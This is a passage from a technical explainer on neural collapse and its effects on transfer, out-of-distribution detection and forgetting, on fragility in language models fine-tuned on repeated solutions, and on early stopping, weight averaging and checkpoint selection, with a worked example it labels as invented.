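Hui and colleagues give a similar example with CIFAR-10. If a network trained to separate animals from objects mapped every new image to one of two points, a classifier using those points could predict only two of the ten original classes, so its accuracy could not exceed 20%.

Real networks do not collapse completely on new images, so how well the breeds can still be told apart depends on the gap between them relative to the scatter within each breed. Suppose that at the early checkpoint the second feature varies within each breed with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its sign gives the right breed for 97.7% of dogs. If later training shrinks the gap tenfold but not the scatter, the figure falls to 57.9%. If it shrinks both tenfold, the figure stays at 97.7%, even though the dogs now lie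 much closer together. Standard measures of collapse count both the gap and the scatter as spread within the class "dog", so they cannot show how much breed information is left.

In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) found that a trained network can retain much of the information that distinguishes examples within a class. They merged CIFAR-10's ten classes into five labels and trained a network on these until it converged. Clustering its features, without using any labels, recovered the original ten classes with 93% accuracy on test images, nearly the accuracy of the same architecture trained on all ten. The differences within each label are small, though, and a new classifier with a penalty on large weights may ignore them unless one rescales the features first.

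### Reusing the features for other classes

Hui and colleagues tested how well networks transfer to a finer classification task at different points in training. They trained a network with three hidden layers to separate odd from even digits on 1,000 MNIST images, and a ResNet-18 to separate animals from objects on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images from eight classes. Each run lasted 100,000 steps. They fine-tuned the whole network from checkpoints saved during each run, using new images with the original labels: 500 images for the ten digits and 10,000 for the eight CIFAR-10 classes. On both datasets, checkpoints that clustered the training examples more tightly had lower test accuracy on the finer task after fine-tuning.

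This is the most direct evidence that late training can harm transfer, because the checkpoints differ only in how long the network had trained. But it does not isolate collapse from the other changes during training. The digit experiment also had only 100 test images for the finer task, so each image counts for one percentage point.

In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) compared training losses instead of stopping times. They trained eight ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with each of nine losses, froze them, and trained linear classifiers on the last-layer features for eight other image datasets. They measured class separation as one minus the ratio of the average cosine distance within classes to the average overall, so complete collapse gives 1. The table shows five of the losses and three of the datasets.

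| Training loss | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Food | Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.0% | 0.349 | 74.6% | 60.3% | 92.0% |
| Cross-entropy with label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.420 | 72.7% | 54.8% | 92.9% |
| Cross-entropy with a penalty on large logits | 77.7% | 0.601 | 68.1% | 48.3% | 92.3% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.641 | 62.0% | 36.7% | 91.1% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.845 | 39.8% | 15.3% | 84.7% |

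Across all nine losses, the rank correlation between class separation and average transfer accuracy was −0.93. A second experiment used only cosine softmax, which computes logits from the angles between features and weight vectors, then divides the logits by a temperature. Raising the temperature from 0.04 to 0.08 increased class separation from 0.562 to 0.770 without changing ImageNet accuracy, which stayed at 77.6%. Transfer accuracy fell from 45.1% to 25.7% on Cars and from 82.2% to 63.2% on a dataset of flowers.

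Kornblith and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each network to classify the original 1,000 ImageNet classes, using 40,000 new images. Networks with greater class separation did substantially better. The researchers describe these networks' features as overfitted to the training classes rather than to the training images.

Fine-tuning the whole network removed most of the difference. On Cars, the 45-point gap between cross-entropy and squared error shrank to 0.1 points (91.3% versus 91.4%). The choice of loss had mainly affected the last few layers, which fine-tuning changes a great deal anyway. Hui and colleagues still found a gap after full fine-tuning, possibly because their much longer training had altered earlier layers too.

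None of the networks in this comparison had entered the terminal phase. Their final training accuracy was between 91.6% and 93.6%. With ordinary cross-entropy, class separation on the training set peaked at epoch 32 and then fell. The experiments show the drawbacks of strong clustering, but not that extra epochs always produce it.

### Why collapse can also help with new classes

Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, argue that collapse makes it easier to learn new classes from a few examples. For two classes, they measure

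V = (variance of class 1 + variance of class 2) / (2 × squared distance between the class means).

They proved that, for k new classes with n labelled examples each, the nearest-mean rule has an expected error of at most 16(k − 1)V(1 + 1/n). With five classes and five examples per class, this bound is 76.8V, so V must be below 0.0013 to guarantee an expected error under 10%. The bound is loose, but tight clusters help because a few examples are enough to locate the mean of a class that occupies a small region.

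To test this, they trained networks on between 5 and 60 source classes, froze them, and fitted a linear classifier to five new classes at a time. With more source classes, the new classes formed tighter clusters and accuracy on them rose. The networks with more source classes also trained on more images, which could explain part of the gain. Their theory assumes that the old and new classes are drawn at random from the same distribution.

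One of their results favours earlier checkpoints. In runs with two tenfold cuts in step size, they first averaged accuracy over epochs 90 to 100. They then used the network from the first 60 epochs that did best on test images of the source classes. With five examples per new class, this change raised accuracy from 72.35% to 74.74% on Mini-ImageNet and from 81.39% to 82.94% on CIFAR-FS, two standard benchmarks for learning from few examples.

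The two groups' measurements conflict less than their conclusions. As Galanti and colleagues added source classes, V rose on the source classes and fell on the new ones. Across their networks, looser clusters of the source classes therefore went with better transfer, as they did for Kornblith and colleagues. Tight clusters of the new classes help transfer, but the network can form them only if training on its original labels led it to keep the differences that separate the new classes.

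*Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) attributes the trade-off to transfer from coarse classes to finer ones, and treats last-layer collapse as compatible with good transfer from a large dataset to smaller ones. Dataset size cannot be the deciding factor, since Kornblith and colleagues transferred from a large dataset to smaller ones and still found a trade-off. Their results fit better with an explanation based on how finely the original labels divide the images. ImageNet has only a few broad types of car, and switching from cross-entropy to cosine softmax lowered the score by 23.6 points on the Cars dataset, which distinguishes 196 models. The same switch lowered the score by 0.9 points on Pets, where 25 of the 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes.

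*Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) refines the condition further, requiring clusters to be tight only along the directions that matter for the new decision. In the dog example, a wide spread along the breed feature does not make dogs harder to separate from cats.

### Recognizing unfamiliar inputs

A classifier gives every image one of its known labels, even when the image shows something it has no label for. Researchers build detectors to catch such images, often by flagging those with unusually low logits. In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) found that the layers best suited to detection were the worst for transfer.

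Researchers trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them on eight other datasets. Each network had two parts. The lower part, the encoder, was trained with an added loss term that kept its features spread out. The upper part, the projector, consisted of two frozen layers with the symmetric geometry of neural collapse built in. Transfer error is the error of a new classifier trained on each part's features. Missed detections are unfamiliar images that are classified as familiar when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar images.

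| Network and part | Within-class spread | Transfer error | Missed detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17, encoder | 2.175 | 41.85% | 87.62% |
| VGG17, projector | 0.393 | 66.36% | 65.10% |
| ResNet-18, encoder | 1.762 | 47.72% | 86.17% |
| ResNet-18, projector | 0.341 | 63.08% | 69.70% |
| Small vision transformer, encoder | 5.769 | 52.63% | 90.89% |
| Small vision transformer, projector | 2.748 | 63.53% | 83.16% |

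An ordinary VGG17 had a transfer error of 49.54% and missed 94.92% of unfamiliar images, so splitting the two jobs improved both. The split raised the error on the original classes by less than half a percentage point. Much of the improvement in transfer depended on replacing batch normalization in the encoder; when it was kept, the transfer error was 51.96%. Even the best detector in the table missed nearly two thirds of unfamiliar images. Harun and colleagues compared layers of finished networks, so their results do not show that detection improves as a network trains longer.

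Later work disagrees about whether tighter clusters help. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that CenterLoss, a loss term that pulls each class's features towards their mean, made detection worse. The method it recommends also causes early collapse, because it rescales all features to the same length, but it measures distances in several layers. The paper therefore argues against using CenterLoss to force clusters and against relying on a single layer.

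*Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) argues that collapse concentrates the features in the few directions that separate the known classes, which makes detectors miss unfamiliar images with a simple geometric structure. If both accounts are right, a later checkpoint could detect some kinds of unfamiliar input better and others worse. Comparing checkpoints therefore requires examples of the unfamiliar inputs the network is likely to receive.

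### When the classifier fails but the features survive

Networks that learn one task after another often get worse at the earlier ones. Researchers measure how much information about an old task remains by freezing the network and training a new linear classifier, called a linear probe, on that task's data. In *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026), a ResNet-18's accuracy on its first task fell to zero after it learned later tasks, but a probe still reached 46.8%, down from 61.6% before the later tasks. The first three of the network's four blocks had lost nothing by this measure, and almost all the damage was in the last block and the classifier.

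Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads Collapse, Features Stay*, distinguish shallow forgetting, where a probe can recover what was lost, from deep forgetting, where it cannot. A common defence against both is replay, which mixes stored examples of old tasks into the new training. They found that a small store was enough to preserve the features, but the classifier needed a much larger one. The gap between the two closed only when the network replayed nearly all the old data.

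Neural collapse helps explain why. When the stored examples of each old class gather at a point, many boundaries separate those points perfectly, but most of these boundaries cut through the wider region where the rest of the class lies. The classifier then fits every stored example but still gets many other images of the same classes wrong.

Without replay, an old class soon looks like one the network never learned. Its average features have almost no component along the directions that separate the current classes. According to the theory of Lanzillotta and colleagues, what remains lies in directions that the training loss no longer affects, so only weight decay shrinks it. With a step size of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.0005, the remainder halves in about 139,000 steps, or 355 epochs on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128. Weight decay also protects old classes indirectly by limiting the growth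 of the current classes' features, which would otherwise mask what is left.

A probe does not always recover everything. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) found that a linear transformation of the features restored most of the lost performance on an old task, but recovery was complete for only one of the training methods tested. With the others, some information had disappeared or become harder to extract. If a probe does well before retraining, a new last layer may be enough.

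### Repeated solutions and later fine-tuning

Something similar can happen to language models that train repeatedly on a few worked solutions. Kopiczko and colleagues found large benefits from such repetition, but measured them as soon as training ended. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, Sheikh (2026) asked whether the resulting ability survives further training on something unrelated.

Sheikh started from Qwen3.5-9B-Base, which already solved 94.7% of the 221 test problems from the harder levels of MATH-500. All the training texts were the model's own correct solutions to other problems, so it learned little new from them, and any later difference had to come from how the training presented them. Every version received 140 updates of 32 solutions each. One version trained on 579 solutions, one per problem, about eight times each. Another trained on 4,480 different solutions once. A third trained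 on the same 579 problems as often as the first, but with a different correct solution nearly every time.

Each version then went through later training that did not teach mathematics. The realistic training was a single epoch of 8,544 everyday instructions at the same step size as before. Two stress tests used 20 updates at three times that step size, either on instructions or on puzzles with answers but no reasoning. In every test, Sheikh opened the model's reasoning block, so that a model that had merely stopped reasoning by default would not count as having lost the ability.

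| Reasoning training | Before the later stage | One epoch of instructions | Stress test, instructions | Stress test, bare answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 94.5% | 95.6% | 91.7% |
| 579 solutions, about eight times each | 95.4% | 86.0% | 59.3% | 22.5% |
| 4,480 solutions, once each | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Same 579 problems, fresh solutions | 94.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 94.2% |

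The last row shows that the small number of problems did not cause the failure. Only the model trained repeatedly on the same texts failed, though its accuracy beforehand did not distinguish it from the others. Its final accuracy was well below the untrained model's, so the later stage did more than undo the reasoning training.

The effect had the same direction in two further runs, with solutions from a stronger model, and in two larger models, but its size varied. In the stress test on instructions, the model trained on repeated solutions lost between 12.6 and 61.1 points more than the once-trained model, depending on the run and the set of problems. The effect also depended on the number of repetitions. After about three passes over the 579 solutions, the 9-billion-parameter model lost little or nothing in either stress test, though larger models already failed one of them.

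A little more training restored the lost ability. After the stress test on instructions, one update on new reasoning problems raised accuracy from 59.3% to 84.7%, and five updates, using 160 examples in total, closed 98% of the gap to the once-trained model. Twenty updates on answers to ordinary chat prompts, which showed the format of reasoning but contained almost no mathematics, worked just as well. Prompting helped much less: adding the word "Wait" whenever the model stopped early recovered 41% of the extra loss after the instructions and 6.5% after the bare answers. The later stage had suppressed the reasoning without erasing it, but the fine-tuned model would still reason badly without further training.

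It is unclear why repetition has this effect. The affected model had become more certain of the tokens it already preferred, and it gave the original model's solutions about 10% less probability per token. To test whether this sharpening caused the damage, Sheikh trained another version once on solutions sampled at a low temperature. By the same measure, this version moved three quarters as far from the original model, yet neither stress test harmed it. Sharpening alone therefore probably does not explain the damage, although the damage might begin only above a level of sharpening that this version did not reach.

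Two precautions worked. Fresh solutions prevented the damage wherever Sheikh tried them on existing skills, but this required collecting up to eight correct solutions per problem instead of one. Replaying two original solutions in each batch of 32 cut the extra loss from 13.1 points to 1.1 in a mild later stage of 60 updates. Sheikh did not test replay in the harsher stages.

These results concern a skill that the model already had. When Sheikh taught it an efficient way to multiply five-digit numbers in base 7, a task it could almost never complete within the token limit, repetition mainly hindered learning. After that training, the version that saw repeated examples solved 37.9% of test problems, compared with 66.3% for the version that saw each example once. Both versions lost the skill in the stress test. All the experiments used LoRA, so full fine-tuning might behave differently.

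The repeated training had not reached the terminal phase, since token accuracy on the training texts was only 90.7%, up from 85.1% for the original model. Fragility can therefore appear well before token accuracy nears 100%, and nobody has yet measured how it grows with further training. Sheikh cites a related 2026 result by Kang and others that more epochs of fine-tuning on reasoning can improve a model's score at first but leave it with a worse score after reinforcement learning on the same skill.

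Long pretraining can also make a language model harder to fine-tune. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), by Springer and others, reports that more pretraining does not always produce a better model after fine-tuning. In its theoretical analysis, the harm is worst when the fine-tuning task differs greatly from the pretraining task, and regularizing the fine-tuning may not prevent it. But pretraining has no terminal phase, so training past a perfect fit cannot be the cause. The paper leaves open how much the optimizer, the training objective and the choice of text affect how severe the harm is.

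## Choosing the stopping point

The best checkpoint for test accuracy can be a poor one for calibrated probabilities, new classes or later fine-tuning. It is therefore usually better to train somewhat past full training accuracy, save checkpoints on the way and choose among them afterwards, in this order:

1. Name the use and the metric that measures it before looking at any results.
2. Divide the labelled data into a training set, a validation set for choosing, and a test set to use once.
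3. Save checkpoints as training accuracy passes, say, 95%, 99% and 99.9%, and then at epochs that grow by a constant factor such as 1.25. Late changes in the weights roughly follow the logarithm of training time, so evenly spaced checkpoints would include many near-copies.
4. At each checkpoint, log the training loss, validation accuracy, validation loss, weight norm, normalized margin and one feature measure, such as the ratio of within-class to between-class spread. For the margin, a low percentile is steadier than the minimum.
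5. Train for a budget fixed in advance. A sensible default is as many epochs again as the run took to reach full training accuracy, because much shorter extensions barely change the direction of the weights.
6. Compare the checkpoints on the chosen metric, example by example.
7. Repeat the run with other random seeds if the result will set the length of future runs.
8. Measure the chosen checkpoint once on the test set.

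This procedure separates two decisions that ordinary early stopping combines, when to end training and which weights to keep.

### Where early stopping came from

Dodier's *Geometry of Early Stopping in Linear Networks* lists two 1990 works among the earliest references on early stopping, one by Weigend and others and one by Morgan and Bourlard. In *Generalization and Parameter Estimation in Feedforward Nets*, Morgan and Bourlard trained networks to recognize German speech sounds. They checked accuracy on separate data after every pass and stopped when it no longer improved. In one experiment, they also kept a third set of data entirely apart from training.

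They then trained networks of six sizes on 64 simulated examples without stopping early. Between 5,000 and 10,000 iterations, the largest network's training accuracy rose from 47% to 91%, while its test accuracy fell from 40.5% to 28.1%. With only 64 test examples, a fall in one network is weak evidence, but test accuracy fell in all six.

Dodier worked out where the method stops. With very small steps, the weights move against the gradient of the training error, so the validation error changes at the rate

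−(gradient of validation error) · (gradient of training error).

The validation error stops falling where its gradient is perpendicular to the training gradient. Late in a run, the training gradient becomes small, so the validation curve flattens whether or not the error is near its minimum.

Dodier showed that, for linear networks, the most probable stopping point is the same whether the validation set is small or unlimited, but with small sets the actual stopping points vary around it. In a simulation with 1,000 validation sets of 20 examples each, the stopping point fell partway through training for 701 sets and before training began for 288, while training never stopped for the other 11.

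Amari, Murata and colleagues found that early stopping gains little when there are very many examples, even if training stops at the best possible time. Stopping early can matter a great deal, however, when a network has more weights than examples. A 2000 paper co-authored by Lawrence and Giles reported that oversized networks generalize well with early stopping, because they pass through stages similar to those that smaller networks learn.

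Early stopping resembles weight decay because both limit how far the weights travel in directions where the loss is nearly flat. For a squared loss with curvature s in some direction, t steps of size η starting from zero cover a share 1 − (1 − ηs)^t of the distance to the minimum. A penalty of strength λ on the squared length of the weights holds them at a share s/(s + λ). If λ = 1/(ηt) and the steps are small, the weights cover nearly 100% of the distance with early stopping and 91% with the penalty in a direction where ηts = 10. Where ηts = 0.1, they cover about 10% and 9%. Doubling the training time is therefore roughly like halving the penalty. But Wu and colleagues showed that in logistic regression with more dimensions than examples, the distance between the two solutions can grow without limit in the worst case.

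### Prechelt's criteria and patience

Real validation curves are jagged, so stopping at the first rise is often premature. In *Early Stopping*, Prechelt shows a curve with 16 local minima, the lowest at epoch 205, before severe overfitting begins at about epoch 400. Training until epoch 400 instead of stopping soon after the first deep minimum, at epoch 45, took about seven times as long and lowered the validation error by 1.1%.

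Prechelt compared three kinds of rule. The first uses the generalization loss, the percentage by which the validation error exceeds its lowest value so far:

GL(t) = 100 × (E_val(t)/E_best(t) − 1).

Training stops when GL passes a threshold, between 1 and 5 in the experiments. The second rule divides GL by training progress,

P(t) = 1,000 × (average training error over five epochs / lowest training error in those epochs − 1),

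so that a network that is still learning quickly gets more time. The third checks the validation error every five epochs and stops after it has risen a set number of times in a row. All three keep the weights with the lowest validation error seen, not the last weights.

Over 1,296 runs, the slowest stopping rules gave about 4% lower test error than the fastest but took about four times as long. The fastest rules matched the best result of any rule in about 60% of runs, compared with about 80% for the slowest. The datasets had at most 7,200 examples and the networks at most 32 hidden units, so these figures are a poor guide to modern runs.

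The progress rule also needs care in the terminal phase. If "error" means the share of misclassified examples, P is undefined at full training accuracy because it divides zero by zero. If it means a training loss that falls as 1/t, P is about 2,000/t, or 10 at epoch 200. Prechelt's backup rule, which triggers when P drops below 0.1, would not stop training until about epoch 20,000.

The common stopping rule today is patience, which ends training when a tracked quantity has gone a set number of epochs without a new best value. In *Don't stop me now*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of quantity matters. They trained every network for a full run, then worked out which checkpoint each rule would have kept and how far its test accuracy fell below the best in the run, as a share of that best accuracy. The table gives the 95th percentile of this shortfall for networks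 trained with cross-entropy. This percentile describes the bad cases rather than the typical ones.

| Data and network | Validation measure | Choose after the full run | Patience of 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, ResNet-50 | Cross-entropy | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Images, ResNet-50 | Accuracy | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| 26 tabular datasets, one hidden layer | Cross-entropy | 12.5% | 17.1% |
| 26 tabular datasets, one hidden layer | Accuracy | 10.4% | 19.8% |

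On images, choosing a checkpoint by validation loss sometimes sacrificed a lot of accuracy, and training to the end did not help, presumably because the loss had reached its minimum early. On the tabular data, validation accuracy was better than loss for choosing a checkpoint but worse for deciding when to stop. Accuracy changes in steps of one example, so on a small validation set it can easily go 20 epochs without a new best while the network is still improving. Shortfalls are measured against the highest of many noisy test scores, so even an ideal rule would show some. The results still support training for a fixed budget and choosing the checkpoint afterwards.

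### Stopping without validation data

Holding out a validation set leaves less data for training, and when labels are noisy, the validation labels are unreliable too. *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (Yuan, Feng and Liu, 2025) proposes Label Wave, which uses only the training set. After each epoch, it counts the training examples whose predicted class has changed since the previous epoch, and averages this count over several epochs. The average falls while the network learns the general pattern. It rises when the network starts to fit wrong labels, because fitting them changes its predictions on other examples. Label Wave keeps the weights from the point where the average reaches its first minimum.

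On CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels randomized, a ResNet-18 checkpoint chosen this way reached 81.6% test accuracy, close to the run's best of 81.8%. Holding out 5% of the data for validation gave 80.3%, and holding out 30% gave 77.4%. Some of the advantage over holding out data comes from training on more images.

Yuan and colleagues say the method does not apply when there is little or no label noise, because the count may then have no clear turning point. The method also stops training before the network has fitted the wrong labels, so a run that follows it never enters the terminal phase and cannot benefit from a second fall in test error.

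Validation data can still be used for training after it has helped choose a stopping point. Prechelt notes that in a real application one would find a reasonable stopping time, add the validation examples to the training set and retrain from scratch. This leaves no validation data for checking the retrained network, so the final test becomes more important.

### Timing repeated data in language models

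For a language model trained repeatedly on a small, valuable dataset, the best number of epochs depends partly on how much other text comes between repetitions. In *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) estimated how long a model with 100 million parameters retains a passage. They compared a checkpoint's loss on unseen text with its loss on text it had seen at various earlier points in training. Loss was lower on the seen text, but this difference mostly disappeared after another 1 to 5 billion tokens of training.

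They then trained a model on 0.8 billion tokens of mathematics, mixing different amounts of web text into each epoch, and tracked its score on MATH-500.

| Tokens per epoch | Epoch at which the score peaked | Total tokens by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 billion | About 30 | 26 billion |
| 0.95 billion | About 125 | 119 billion |
| 1.6 billion | About 175 | 280 billion |

Doubling the epoch size again, to 3.2 billion tokens, brought no further benefit. A fixed limit such as four epochs would have ended all of these runs far too early. But the later peaks required much more training, and the highest score came from the middle row.

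The spacing between repetitions cannot be the whole explanation, because adding 0.05 billion tokens of web text to all-mathematics training data hardly changed the spacing but greatly improved the scores. The added variety must have helped in some other way. Zuo and colleagues tested one small model on one subject and have not yet built a scheduler that adjusts repetition during training. Some of their runs improved again after the first peak, so the first decline is not always a safe place to stop.

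### Averaging weights and the step-size schedule

Two epochs of the same run usually have different learning rates, so comparing their checkpoints doesn't isolate the effect of training longer. A checkpoint saved before the learning rate is cut looks worse than it would if the schedule had been planned to end there.

Averaging the weights of several nearby checkpoints removes much of the bouncing that a large step size causes, without further training. If the loss rises with the square of the distance from a minimum, averaging ten independent positions around it reduces the excess loss tenfold. Checkpoints from adjacent steps are not independent, so the averaged checkpoints need to be some steps apart. Networks with batch normalization also need their stored statistics recomputed for the averaged weights.

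Weight averaging goes back to work by Polyak and Ruppert around 1990. In *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?*, Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping (2025) tested two versions on seven large tasks, including image classification, translation and speech recognition. On average, the averaged weights reached a preset validation score in 78% of the usual number of steps. The best averaging window was about 1% of the training budget, or three to four epochs of a 350-epoch run. Final scores improved only slightly, because the schedule had already lowered the learning rate by then.

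Ajroldi and colleagues found that averaged checkpoints performed much like a run with a faster decay, but that averaging could not fully replace the schedule. *Through the River* (2025) reports that, for language models, a constant step size with averaging matches decayed schedules at any point in training. The disagreement matters little for choosing a checkpoint. Comparing averaged versions of the candidates is fairer than comparing the raw checkpoints, and a separate run with a shorter schedule can confirm the result.

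### A worked decision

The following log is invented. An image classifier reaches full training accuracy around epoch 110, and its schedule cuts the step size at epochs 117 and 233. The validation set has 10,000 images.

| Epoch | Validation accuracy | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 93.1% | 0.27 |
| 200 | 93.6% | 0.31 |
| 350 | 93.7% | 0.36 |

By epoch 200, the validation loss is 15% above its value at epoch 120, so Prechelt's first rule with a 5% threshold would already have ended the run. The same rule applied to the error rate would let the run continue at every row, because each value is a new low (6.9%, then 6.4%, then 6.3%).

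The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n images is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 0.24 percentage points at 93.7%. For the difference between two accuracies measured on separate sets of images, the standard error would be about 0.35 points. By that standard, even the 0.6-point gain between epochs 120 and 350 could be chance.

But all three checkpoints classified the same images, and most images are easy for all of them or hard for all of them. Only the images that exactly one of two checkpoints gets right affect the difference. If there are b + c such images, the standard error is about √(b + c)/n. With invented counts:

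| Epochs compared | Only earlier correct | Only later correct | Gain, points | Standard error, separate images | Standard error, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 and 200 | 105 | 155 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| 200 and 350 | 95 | 105 | 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| 120 and 350 | 120 | 180 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.17 |

The paired comparison shows that epochs 200 and 350 are both better than epoch 120 by about three standard errors or more, but it doesn't show which of the two is better.

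For plain classification, either of the later checkpoints will do. Stopping future runs at epoch 200 would cut training by 43%, but we can't tell from the log how well such a run would do. A 200-epoch schedule of the same shape would cut the step size at about epochs 67 and 133 and end at the lowest step size, which the logged run had not reached by epoch 200. The next test is to train with both schedules from several seeds and compare the results seed by seed. Suppose the longer schedule's advantage in five pairs of runs is 0.1, −0.1, 0.3, 0 and 0.2 points. The average is 0.1 with a standard error of 0.07, which is too uncertain to justify the extra 150 epochs.

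Epoch 120 has the lowest loss, which favors it when reliable probabilities matter, but the later checkpoints may only be overconfident, which temperature scaling can correct. To check, one can fit a temperature for each checkpoint on half of the validation images, measure the loss on the other half, then swap the halves. If the losses after scaling are 0.24, 0.22 and 0.23, epoch 200 is the best choice, used with its temperature. Berta and colleagues found that choosing by the loss after scaling gave a lower test loss across various kinds of networks and data. If the deployment software cannot apply a temperature, epoch 120 is the safer choice. In both cases, calibration also needs checking on data similar to the data the model will be used on.

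This log can't be used to choose a checkpoint for reuse on other classes, because neither column measures what information the features carry beyond the current labels. If the new classes are finer divisions of the old ones, epoch 120 is a reasonable first candidate, and a checkpoint from before the network reached full training accuracy is also worth testing. To compare checkpoints, one can train a new classifier on each one's frozen features, using a small labelled sample from the new task. If the whole network will be fine-tuned, a short fine-tuning run from each checkpoint is more informative.

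The chosen checkpoint's validation score is probably a little too high, because picking the highest of several noisy scores favours those that are high by chance. If 20 equally good checkpoints had independent errors of 0.1 points, the highest-scoring one would look about 0.19 points better than it was. A single measurement on the test set gives a fair estimate. Trying another checkpoint after a disappointing test result would turn the test set into a second validation set.

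### Warning signs

| Sign | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss rises while accuracy holds | Growing overconfidence | Validation loss after temperature scaling |
| Validation loss and error both rise | The network is fitting wrong labels | Recheck a few hundred training labels; compare an earlier checkpoint with a longer run |
| Accuracy jumps just after a step-size cut | The schedule, not the extra epochs | Average nearby checkpoints, or cut the step size sooner in a copy of the run |
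| Training accuracy is perfect but validation accuracy is at chance | Memorization, possibly before grokking | Short runs with more data or different weight decay |
| Computed loss is exactly zero on most training examples | Rounding | Recompute the loss at higher precision |
| The best epoch changes from seed to seed | Differences smaller than the noise | Compare epochs within each seed; choose the earlier one if they tie |
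| Classes cluster tightly on training images only | Collapse that does not extend to new images | A new classifier on frozen features, if reuse matters |
| A fine-tuned language model's validation loss rises | Strong preference for one wording, or real decline | Token accuracy, task scores and the share of finished answers |
| Reward is flat and Pass@k is falling | Loss of rarer solutions | An earlier checkpoint, or training that skips solved problems |
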